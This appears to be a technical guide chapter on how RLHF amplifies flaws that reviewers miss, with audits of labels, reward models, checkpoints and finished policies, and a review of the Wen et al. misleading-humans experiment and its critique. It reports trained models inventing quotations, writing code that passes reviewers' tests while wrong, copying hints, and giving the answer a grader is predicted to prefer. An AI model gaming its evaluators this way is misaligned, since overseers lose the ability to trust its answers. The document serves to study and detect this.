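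They also rewarded the proof-writing model for assessing its own work accurately. When prompted to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to label the proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws. The new reward gave the proof a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment a weight of 0.24. A worthless proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 0.24, while the same proof rated as perfect gets nothing. This encourages the model to report flaws, but only those the grader can detect.

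### Testing the reward model with matched pairs

After auditing the labels used to train the reward model, the developer should test what the model learned from them before the policy's training begins. Overall accuracy on held-out labels is not an adequate test, because those labels contain the same kinds of reviewer error. The developer needs pairs of answers that differ only in one assumption and whatever follows from it, with a gold label showing which answer is right.

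Existing tests suggest that this could be hard for current reward models. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) pairs sound and flawed formal proofs. General-purpose model judges were nearly perfect when the flaw was misplaced Python code. When elaborate structure hid the bad reasoning, they were right 0–2% of the time, and the best model of any kind reached 60%. A judge was scored as correct only if it chose the sound proof in both orders, so some of those failures may come from a bias toward whichever proof came first.

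For each of many prompts, Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with a mistaken user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts.

The reward model may also barely use the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted the question and left only the solution. This changed the scores of several small reward models for maths less than deleting half of the solution's steps did. With 16 solutions to choose from, one of these models picked a correct one 66.5% of the time with the question and 66.1% without it. Changing the numbers in the question had a much larger effect, so these models did react when question and solution visibly clashed. The pump error produces no such clash, because both 1% figures match the prompt and the only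 evidence against the answer is a sentence that the answer never mentions.

A good matched pair should therefore vary the prompt too. Here is one for the pumps:

- **Tidy answer:** "Each pump fails in 1% of years. The failures are independent, so both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of years, or 1 in 10,000."
- **Shared-cause answer:** "Each pump fails in 1% of years. Half of that risk is shared, so both fail in about 0.005 + 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.005025 of years, or 1 in 200."

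The developer scores both answers under the original prompt, then under a second prompt in which the pumps have separate supplies and fail independently. The second prompt makes the tidy answer correct. Scores are only comparable within a prompt, so the developer checks which answer scores higher under each one.

| Higher score when the supply is shared | Higher score when the pumps are independent | Likely explanation |
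|---|---|---|
| Shared-cause answer | Tidy answer | The reward model uses the relevant sentence |
| Tidy answer | Tidy answer | It favours the simpler calculation |
| Shared-cause answer | Shared-cause answer | It favours length or apparent sophistication |
| Tidy answer | Shared-cause answer | It reacts to the prompt in the wrong direction |

Only the first row is a pass. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the two answers the same way both times, so it would get half of the individual comparisons right but pass none of the pairs.

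The developer should then delete "The failures are independent, so" from the tidy answer and repeat the test. The original pump answer never states its assumption, and a reward model may have learned to respond to the word "independent" without learning to detect when an argument relies on independence.

One pair proves little, so the test needs a few hundred pairs covering different subjects and kinds of assumption. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite an answer so that one feature, such as jargon, is stronger while others, such as length, stay roughly equal. It then compares the reward model's preferences with people's. People's preferences are the right standard for matters of taste, but they may be the source of the problem when an answer contains a false assumption, so the gold label in those cases should come from a calculation or from experts with enough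 time to check the answer.

Careless editing can make a planted flaw easy to detect. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested a model judge on 720 maths solutions, each in one unedited and four edited versions. One edit cut the last quarter of the reasoning and left a visible seam, which a judge could spot without following the argument. Another replaced the correct final value with the same wrong number wherever it appeared, so the solution stayed consistent. The second edit is the better template for assumption-level errors, because every later figure has to follow from the false premise. Otherwise, the reward model may pass the test simply by noticing bad arithmetic.

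The developer should set the pass mark in advance and report each type of flaw separately. If the reward model passes 150 of 200 pairs, its pass rate is 75%, give or take 6 points. Showing the same pairs to the original reviewers would help explain the failures. If the reviewers also prefer the flawed answers, the reward model probably learned that preference from their labels. If they choose correctly, the reward model has probably learned a shortcut or seen too few such pairs.

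A reward model that passes a matched-pair test may still be unsafe to train against. Hahm and colleagues also tested four public reward models that had not been trained on the tainted labels. On matched pairs, these models scored the answer with "AI" higher only 13–30% of the time, so they would have passed easily. Yet when they were used to select among the tampered model's own answers, the word still became more common, because the answers containing it were better in other ways. A developer should therefore also score ordinary answers from the policy, both flawed and sound, and check which group scores higher.

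## Optimising the policy: how approved flaws spread

Training the policy can turn a small reward advantage into a large change in how often the model makes a particular mistake. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens. They study agreement with users' false beliefs, but their main theorem covers any trait of an answer that can be measured on a bounded scale, including a hidden flaw such as the independence assumption in the pump answer.

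### Reweighting the starting model's answers

The training objective trades reward against distance from the starting model. If the developer could solve it exactly, the trained policy would be

$$\pi_\beta^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Training multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rescaling factor $Z$ is the average multiplier over the starting model's answers. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by 148 at $\beta = 5$.

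Now let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer contains the hidden flaw and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $g$ is then the share of flawed answers. After training, that average is the starting model's average of $g \times e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the original share gives the covariance result:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta^{*}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

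The covariance is positive if flawed answers get larger multipliers on average than the rest. So a trait becomes more common exactly when it is over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers, with the highest rewards weighted most heavily.

The formula does not account for why reviewers approve flawed answers. They may like something about the flawed answer, or the flaw may merely appear in answers that are good in other ways, as the keyword did in the *Alignment Tampering* experiment. The covariance is the same in both cases, so training has the same result.

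For a trait that is either present or absent, the result takes a simpler form:

$$\text{change in share} = \frac{p_1\, p_0\, (m_1 - m_0)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of the starting model's answers with and without the flaw, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average multipliers in the two groups. The flaw spreads if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. How far it spreads also depends on $p_1 p_0$, which is close to zero if the starting model almost never produces the flaw.

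Suppose the tidy pump answer has a reward advantage of 0.24 and all the other answers are sound. At $\beta = 5$, a model that initially gave the tidy answer 40% of the time would end up giving it 69% of the time. A model that started at 1% would reach only about 3%. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about agreement with the user, which training can hardly amplify if the starting model gives the same answers whatever the user believes.

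When $\beta$ is small, comparing multipliers reduces to comparing average rewards. At larger $\beta$ the average can mislead, because the multiplier grows so fast with the score that a few very high scores can dominate. In an invented example, every sound answer scores 0, while 95% of flawed answers score −0.5 and the other 5% score +2. The flawed answers average −0.375, which is worse than the sound answers. If flawed answers make up 20% of all answers at the start, their share falls to 19% at $\beta = 1$ but rises to 43% at $\beta = 2$.

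### Sound answers rise, then fall

Real models also make mistakes that reviewers do catch, and these change the result. Suppose the starting model's answers to a set of prompts are 50% sound, 20% flawed in a way that reviewers tend to miss, and 30% visibly flawed. Sound answers get a reward of 0 and visibly flawed ones get −2. Answers with hidden flaws get +0.24, the advantage from the earlier break-even calculation when only 30% of reviewers notice the flaw. The reweighting formula gives the following shares.

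| Optimisation strength ($\beta$) | Sound | Hidden flaw | Visible flaw | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 50% | 20% | 30% | −0.55 |
| 1 | 63% | 32% | 5% | −0.03 |
| 2 | 60% | 39% | 1% | +0.08 |
| 5 | 43% | 57% | 0% | +0.14 |
| 10 | 18% | 82% | 0% | +0.20 |

At first, training nearly eliminates visible errors and raises the share of sound answers by 13 percentage points. That share peaks at about $\beta = 1.1$ and falls back to 50% by $\beta = 3.8$, when all the other answers have hidden flaws.

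The turn occurs because, under the formula, a group's share grows as long as its reward is above the current average. At the start, visible errors hold the average down, so sound answers score above it. Once those errors are nearly gone, almost all the other answers contain hidden flaws and score slightly higher, so sound answers fall below the average.

Average reward rises all the way through, so a developer watching only that number would see steady progress.

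If 50% of reviewers notice the flaw instead of 30%, its reward in the same calculation is −0.41. At $\beta = 5$ the policy would then give sound answers about 95% of the time, compared with 43% before, even though reviewers still miss the flaw half the time. Strong optimisation makes the flaw more common when the detection rate is below the break-even point and less common when it is above, which is a good reason to spend money on the review stage before longer training.

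Even with a reward of −0.41, the share of hidden flaws rises slightly at first, from 20% to 21% at $\beta = 0.5$, because visible errors disappear faster. A small early rise in hidden flaws therefore doesn't prove that the reward favours them over sound answers. The ratio of hidden flaws to sound answers is a better guide. It falls from 0.40 to 0.33 in this case, while with a reward of +0.24 it rises from the start.

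These rewards are invented, and the calculation gives every answer in a group the same score. Real scores vary within each group, so the shares would change less regularly.

### The same effect without training

Best-of-N sampling leaves the model itself unchanged, but Shapira and colleagues show that it also amounts to a reweighting of the model's answers. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. The answer $y$ wins if the other $N-1$ samples all score no higher, which, ignoring ties, has probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. The change in a trait's average is

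$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\; U^{\,N-1}\big)$$

So a trait becomes more common if it is over-represented among the answers most likely to win. With 16 samples, an answer at the 95th percentile beats the other 15 about 46% of the time, while an answer at the median almost never does.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the reward gap doesn't matter. In the three-group example, an answer with a hidden flaw wins whenever the $N$ answers include at least one. That happens 59% of the time with $N = 4$ and 97% with $N = 16$. These figures are a worst case, because the scores of sound and flawed answers would normally overlap, and sound answers would then win more often.

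This formula describes the procedure exactly, unlike the one for trained policies, because there is no training that might fall short of the optimum. The procedure is also easy to try, since it needs only the starting model and the reward model.

### Does the reward gap predict what happens?

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions from existing benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. They added a user's mistaken belief to each question. The user either suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure, or challenged the model's initial answer and asked whether it was sure.

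Public reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of these prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model. On the rest, the reward favoured the correction or neither answer, so the scores clearly depended on accuracy.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-N to a model that hadn't been through RLHF. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. After PPO training, the model also agreed with users' mistakes more often overall.

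The best-of-N result is partly built in, because if the reward model ranks agreeing answers higher, choosing the top-ranked answer will produce more agreement. The researchers measured the gap on answers that a different model wrote, half with instructions to agree and half with instructions to correct. The test also showed that they could use this gap to predict the direction of change among answers that the tested model wrote without such instructions.

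The test doesn't show that the gap predicts the size of the change. The reward models are public, and those inside leading companies may have different gaps. The theory also assumes a reward model with unlimited data and a perfectly optimised policy. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training could depart from the theory, for example if the policy learns to produce gibberish that the reward model scores too highly. Agreement with the user is easy to spot in an answer, but nobody has made the same measurement for unstated assumptions, which would need experts to label the answers first.

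### A shortcut that spread under a perfect reward

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, tested a step-by-step version of the covariance result in real training runs. For a single training update, the change in a trait's average level is

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $s$ is how strongly an answer shows the trait and $\omega$ is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. This is the selection part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. The full equation has a second part for changes in the trait itself, but that part is zero for anything visible in the text. A given answer either rests on a false assumption or doesn't, whichever version of the model wrote it.

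The researchers first used a toy policy that chose among 16 possible actions for each of 512 prompts, so that they could calculate everything exactly. The reward depended only on the quality of an action. They made a second trait, which had no effect on reward, more or less common among high-quality actions. The trait spread when it was linked to high quality and declined when it was linked to poor quality, as the equation predicted.

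They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested one of the four options. The model earned reward only for the correct answer, whatever the hint. The share of hints that were right varied across runs, from 10% to 90%.

Training took 100 updates, and every five updates the researchers measured how much wrong hints swayed the model on a fixed set of 512 questions. To separate the effect of the hint from ordinary mistakes, they compared how often the model picked a particular wrong option when the hint pointed to it with how often it picked that option when the hint pointed to another wrong one. The covariance estimates, added up over the updates, closely matched the measured changes. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong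 hint.

The reward in this experiment checked the final answer perfectly, but the model still learned a habit that produces wrong answers. It learned to copy the hint because, in training, copying gave the right answer more often than the model's alternatives did. A stronger model that could do the sums would presumably have gained less from copying.

The habit of multiplying probabilities without checking that events are independent could spread in the same way if most probability questions in the training set involve independent events, even if reviewers never make a mistake. Reviewers who miss the exceptions make this worse, because the habit then isn't penalised on those questions either. More careful reviewing corrects only those misses. The training set also needs enough questions about events with shared causes for the habit to lose significant reward.

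*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called trait selection decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common in a given run, so that developers can address the cause.

### Checking the policy at several strengths

After auditing the labels and testing the reward model with matched pairs, a developer has a third chance to catch the problem during the policy's training. The developer saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, as optimisation strength increases and has experts check answers from each one.

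1. Choose a fixed set of prompts that the policy won't see in training.
2. Train policies at several values of $\beta$, or save checkpoints along one run, and keep the starting model for comparison.
3. Sample answers from each version and shuffle them together, so that the experts can't tell which version wrote which answer.
4. Have the experts give each answer a gold label of sound, hidden flaw or visible flaw. The developer should fix the rule for "hidden" in advance, for instance that most ordinary reviewers miss it.
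5. Compare the three shares, and the ratio of hidden flaws to sound answers, across the versions.

Separate runs at different values of $\beta$ fit the theory best but take more compute than using checkpoints from a single run. However, an early checkpoint isn't quite the policy that a smaller $\beta$ would have produced. With either method, the developer can measure each version's KL divergence from the starting model and use that as a common scale.

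One check at the end of training isn't enough. In the three-group example, a developer who compared only the starting model with the policy at $\beta = 3.8$ would find 50% sound answers in both and might conclude that training had not affected correctness, even though the policy at $\beta = 1$ was considerably better than either. When a few flawed answers have very high scores, a single early check would be just as misleading, because the flaw declines before it spreads.

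The experts should count hidden flaws separately, because they give an earlier warning than the share of sound answers. Between $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the share of sound answers drops by less than 3 percentage points, and the experts would have to check about 2,750 answers from each version before the drop exceeded the 95% margin of error. Hidden flaws rise by 7 points over the same interval, and the experts would need only about 360 answers per version to detect the rise by the same standard. Using the same prompts for both versions should somewhat reduce the number of answers needed.

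The choice of prompts matters as much as the number. Soubki and colleagues tested their models only on wrong hints. Had they used hints that were right 90% of the time, a model that copied every hint would have scored 90% and looked good at arithmetic. Similarly, an audit for the pump error needs many questions in which events share a cause. It also needs some in which the events are independent, because otherwise a policy that had learned to report a shared cause every time would pass.

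Before training, a developer could run the same audit with best-of-N, using perhaps 1, 4 and 16 samples from the starting model. If answers with hidden flaws become more common relative to sound ones as N grows, they are overrepresented among the answers the reward model scores highest, and training against it will probably have the same effect. Finding no such increase is weaker evidence, because training can push the policy towards answers that the starting model would hardly ever write, and even 16 samples are unlikely to include one.

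Outsiders can also make this kind of comparison when developers publish their checkpoints. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning to repeat a test by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The test tracks whether a model becomes more inclined to please its grader as training goes on. The effect didn't appear in Olmo 3, so a trait that spreads in one training run may not spread in another, and developers should repeat the audit for each new model.

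### When the model believes a different answer

Experts who check only final answers would catch a hidden flaw but not learn the reason for it. A model might detect that the pumps share a supply and still answer 1 in 10,000, because it predicts that the grader will want that answer. If the grader misses the false assumption, this model gets the same reward as one that never detected the shared supply.

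The experts should therefore also read the model's reasoning, where available, and record whether the model considered the right answer before giving the wrong one. A model that missed the shared power supply may need more examples of shared causes. If it identified the supply but left it out because it predicted that the grader would prefer 1 in 10,000, more examples with the same grader would only train it further to predict the grader's preferences.

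## Testing whether approval rises faster than correctness

Expert checks on saved versions of the policy can show that hidden flaws are spreading, but not whether ordinary reviewers would still catch them. To find that out, a developer needs a fourth audit, a before-and-after test of whether reviewers approve more of the trained policy's answers than of the starting model's, and whether the extra approvals go to correct answers.

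### How the test works

1. Choose questions with gold labels, and collect an answer to each one from the starting model and from the trained policy.
2. Have reviewers judge the answers under their normal working conditions, without telling them which model wrote what. No reviewer should get the same question twice, because the second judgement would benefit from the first.
3. For each model, record how many answers are correct and how many the reviewers approve.
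4. Compare the false positive rates on the questions that both models got wrong.

The first three steps aren't enough, because approval can outrun correctness for a harmless reason. If $c$ is the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that reviewers approve, and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{approval} = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose half the answers are correct both before and after training. Approval rises by 10 points if $t$, the share of correct answers that reviewers approve, goes from 70% to 90%, perhaps because the policy now explains its correct answers better. Approval also rises by 10 points if $f$, the share of wrong answers that reviewers approve, goes from 30% to 50%, which means the policy has become better at getting wrong answers past reviewers.

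Step 4 uses only questions the model gets wrong both before and after training, because training changes which questions it gets wrong. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of errors on easy-to-check questions and 60% on hard ones. The starting model gets 30 of each wrong, so its false positive rate is 40%. Training then fixes 20 of the easy ones, which raises the rate to 50% even though none of the remaining 40 errors has become more convincing. The starting model's rate on those same 40 questions was also 50%.

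Restricting the test to questions that both models get wrong means a developer has to collect many more questions. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 40% to 60% requires about 95 questions that both models get wrong. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% with the same probability requires about 385, so if both models fail on a quarter of the questions, the developer has to collect more than 1,500.

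### The main experiment with human reviewers

Wen and colleagues, whose programming task appeared at the start, ran this test on two tasks and presented the results at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. The human part of the test took 150 hours.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The gold label came from three to five people who had no time limit. The reviewers were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage but had only three minutes per question. A typical passage was about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, so they had time to search it but not to read it all.

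In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly, cheated or were careless in a training round.

Reviewers rated their confidence that the output was correct from 0% to 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. They earned $3 for a correct judgement on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one. On the programming task, a judgement made with full confidence earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong.

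The researchers used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the general one on the preferences of users of the website Chatbot Arena across all kinds of prompts. For the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest unit tests, as described earlier.

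| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | False positive rate, both models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward.

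The approval column alone would have been misleading, because approval rose least with the task-specific reward, where reviewers' judgement deteriorated most. If correctness stayed exactly level, the two columns together imply that wrongly approved answers rose by about 11 percentage points of all answers in that setting, and wrongly rejected ones by about 5. The wrong rejections lowered the approval rate, which partly hid the rise in wrong approvals.

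Reviewers tried at least as hard when judging the trained policy's work. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of reviewers in the three settings, so the result did not come from a few who were easily fooled.

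Reporting these increases to a decimal place overstates their precision. The false positive rates come from roughly 100 questions per setting, so each increase has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. In the programming setting, the rise in reviewers' error rates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness and had people review 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. On the reading task, reviewers often chose "unsure" because nothing had rewarded the model for explaining itself well. So the imperfect reward seems responsible. But this control can't show which imperfection matters, because the answer key supplies all the information that a learned reward model might lack.

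### What made the wrong answers convincing

Reviewers gave reasons for their verdicts, so the researchers could see what had persuaded them. Both the starting model and the trained policy invented evidence on the reading task, but the starting model's inventions were often irrelevant or nonsensical. In one example about open-access journals, the trained policy supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. The reviewer accepted the answer, citing the statistics.

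The trained policy also picked out real sentences that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments were more consistent than the starting model's. The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and this contradiction exposed the error. When the trained policy's reasoning contained a fallacy, it was usually subtler.

Many of these errors are in the assumptions. If the invented statistics were real, the rest of the argument would follow, so a reviewer who looks for contradictions within it won't find any. The reviewers also didn't have time to check the quotations against a long passage.

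The programs changed in a similar way. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, whereas the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests, even though those tests weren't used in training. In one case, the trained policy's program passed 27% of the full test set and the starting model's passed 58%, but the reviewer rejected the better program and approved the worse one. The trained policy also wrote more tangled code, with fewer helper functions, so reviewers had to rely on their tests instead of following the logic. And it made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The tidy pump answer has the same advantage over the one with the arithmetic slip.

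A probe, the method that detected other researchers' planted flaws but not these errors, compares the model's internal activations when it answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it is a helpful AI. It then checks which of the two the activations resemble while the model writes a program. Wen and colleagues replaced the simple comparison with a small neural network and tried many settings, but that didn't help. One possible reason is that the planted flaws depended on a trigger, and the model's activations may reflect whether the trigger is present. A model that writes a wrong program because it can't find the right one might have no comparable internal signal.

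### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, written for the ICLR 2026 blog track. They ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward and again found that reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that came with the code answered B in 88.5% of cases.

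Chandna and colleagues traced this to the models' input. The code cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough to determine the answer, and it answered no for 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories. The reward model received only the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, without any of the story.

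Under these conditions the policy usually couldn't determine which answer was right, and the reward model couldn't have identified it anyway. The reward model could still score how good an argument sounded, so training made the arguments sound better.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full story available to both models. They used a newer base model, Llama 3.1 8B, because Llama 2 can't process texts that long. They also had the policy reason before answering, and gave the reward model a more detailed prompt that marked which quotations really appeared in the story. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. To measure how much of the improvement came from the story, they repeated the new set-up with the story cut and withheld as before.

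| Run | Story | Accuracy before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | Cut for the policy, withheld from the reward model | About 52% → 50% |
| Corrected, with newer model and prompts | Complete for both | 49% → 72% |
| Newer model and prompts only | Cut and withheld as in the original | Stayed close to the 50% of guessing |

The last run shows that the policy became more accurate only when it had the story. Even without the story, though, accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, which complicates the explanation. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have caused that change, and Chandna and colleagues didn't separate their effects. They take the change as a sign that the original result is fragile, but they count only falling accuracy as reward hacking. Approval also rises faster than correctness when accuracy stays flat and arguments become more persuasive.

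The programming task had milder faults. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that reviewers found hard to follow. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on this task, but they didn't rerun that training.

### Was the limited information a fault?

The original team disagreed that these were bugs. In a reply published with the December 2025 version of the critique, they said that flaws in the reward were part of the design, meant to simulate imperfect supervision. They left the long text out of the reward model's input because people with little time can't check a long text either. They also pointed out that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They stand by the word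 "unintended" because they never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception as such, though they accept that people may draw that line in different places.

This is partly persuasive, because reviewers in real projects do judge answers without all the relevant material, which misdirects training, as discussed earlier under partial views. Using a reward model that is not given the story is one way to simulate such reviewers.

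It's a poor simulation of the reviewers in this experiment, though, who had the passage and three minutes to look things up. Chandna and colleagues add that in the earlier research that inspired the design, judges without the passage had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. The design also doesn't justify withholding the story from the policy, since a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to train a model on questions it couldn't answer. Readers of the paper had little chance of noticing that the passage was missing. An appendix lists the inputs for each stage of training without mentioning a passage, but the main text describes the set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline and doesn't discuss the omission.

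That description has shaped how others use the result. *The Policy Cliff*, for instance, calls it a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of its theory.

The re-examination covers only one of the three settings, and each run took eight high-end processors about three days on an academic budget. Nobody repeated the human study, so we don't know whether reviewers would still approve more wrong answers from the corrected policy. That policy still gets 28% of answers wrong, and those answers might be more convincing than the starting model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues argue that a policy has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people in the same way. That's reasonable, but average accuracy can rise while the remaining errors get harder to spot, as the three-group calculation in the last section showed.

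Both sides agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in systems trained on user ratings. The human measurements also remain valid, because those reviewers did approve more wrong answers from those policies. It is still unclear how large the effect is in an ordinary pipeline, where both models receive what they need. The published figures of about 24 points for reading are probably too high. The 18-point figure for programming is more reliable, but it comes from a reward that ran only two tests.

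### Newer studies

No newer study repeats the full test with people, but several cover parts of it. In *RLHS*, 200 people shopped with a chatbot that had a complete table of product features, which the shoppers couldn't see. The chatbot had trained on ratings that a simulated customer gave right after each conversation. People rated it 3.74 out of 5 right after using it, but 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their requirements, and 64% regretted their decision.

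A second chatbot was trained on ratings given after the simulated customer learned how the purchase turned out. Its immediate rating was 3.69 and its later rating was 3.71, with 23% regret. Immediate approval therefore couldn't distinguish the two chatbots. The human study didn't include the model from before training, so it can't show how much approval rose. In simulation, however, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell.

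*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that, in experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, post-training methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Persuasion was the goal of that training, so the result shows what can happen when training rewards persuasion, but not how often ordinary training rewards it.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran a close equivalent of the before-and-after test with an AI judge. A small model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without the answer key, and trained with DPO on those verdicts. On 1,319 test problems, the judge's approval rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers it approved rose from 65% to 91%. When the answer key replaced the judge in training, approval didn't inflate.

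The judge had the complete problem, so missing information can't explain this result. But Zhou had deliberately used an answer format that lowered the policy's accuracy by preventing it from reasoning before it answered. When the policy could reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 points after training. Part of the difference is that approval can exceed correctness by at most $1-c$, the share of wrong answers, which is small when the policy is accurate.

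The outcome also varied between training runs. With another model, only three of five runs showed the inflation, so a developer who tests a single run could easily miss it.

Zhou found that the judge still had a false positive rate of 72% when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the policy's answer. This is Zhou's most useful finding, because human reviewers could try the same method. A reviewer who first works out 1 in 200 for the pumps won't accept 1 in 10,000. But the method won't catch the error if the reviewer also assumes the pumps fail independently, because they will get 1 in 10,000 too.

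### Checking what each model receives

These experiments differ in many ways, but they suggest that approval is likely to rise faster than correctness when the evaluator lacks the material that decides the answer. In the original reading task, neither the policy nor the reward model had that material. In the shopping study, the chatbot had it but the simulated customer didn't. In the corrected reading task, both the policy and the reward model had it, and accuracy rose by 23 points.

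A developer can check this before training, at little cost:

- Take 100 training examples exactly as the policy will receive them, after any shortening, and have someone try to determine the right answer from that text alone.
- Do the same with the reward model's input.
- Run a short training with gold labels as the reward. If accuracy doesn't rise even then, the policy probably can't learn the task from what it receives.
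- Count how often the policy gives each answer. A policy that chooses the same letter 98% of the time isn't reading the question.

If the software cuts off the pump manual before the sentence about the shared supply, nothing in the policy's input shows that the failures are linked, and its best response is to ask what the pumps share. A reward model without that sentence has no basis for scoring that question above a confident answer of 1 in 10,000.

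The developer should include some training questions in the test and report their results separately. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that wrong answers that an AI judge had rewarded did not carry over from the training questions to new ones, so a test that uses only new questions would miss them.

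## Acting on a failed audit: relabel, correct the reward or roll back

A developer can audit the labels, the reward model, the saved checkpoints and the finished policy. The table shows what a failure in each implies and how far back the developer has to go.

| Audit point | What a failure implies | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Reviewers approve too many flawed answers | Relabel, and change the review task if many reviewers make the same mistake. No model needs retraining yet |
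| Reward model | Flawed answers score higher than sound ones | If reviewers also prefer the flawed answers, go back to the labels. If they don't, add matched pairs to the training data and refit the reward model |
| Checkpoints | Hidden flaws are spreading relative to sound answers | Stop the run, correct the reward or the mix of prompts, and train again from the starting model |
| Finished policy | Reviewers approve more wrong answers than they did before training | Withhold or withdraw the policy, find the earliest stage at fault, and redo that stage and everything after it |

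Each row requires more work than the one above it. A developer who finds a wrong label before training only has to have it reviewed again, but one who finds it afterwards may lose a whole training run. A developer who adds matched pairs to the training data also needs new pairs for the next test.

### Better labels don't repair an old policy

Labels affect a policy only during training, so correcting them afterwards doesn't change its answers. The developer has to retrain the policy, and the result depends on which version of the model the retraining starts from.

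Suppose a policy gives the tidy pump answer 99% of the time and a sound answer otherwise. The developer corrects enough labels to make the tidy answer's reward 0.41 lower than a sound one's, the gap that would result if half of reviewers had noticed the flaw. If training continues from this policy at $\beta = 5$, with the penalty now measuring distance from it, sound answers rise from 1% to only about 7%. If training restarts from the original model, which gave the tidy answer 40% of the time, sound answers reach 92%. Continued training also has few sound answers to reward, since eight attempts at the question have only an 8% chance of producing even one.

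In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared ways to choose the starting model for each of four rounds of training. In each round they collected new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, fitted a new reward model and trained again. Restarting from the original model each time, with the labels from all rounds pooled, was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round's version got worse in the second round and never recovered, partly because their answers had become too uniform. Starting from a blend of earlier versions gave steady improvement but didn't fix the worst runs.

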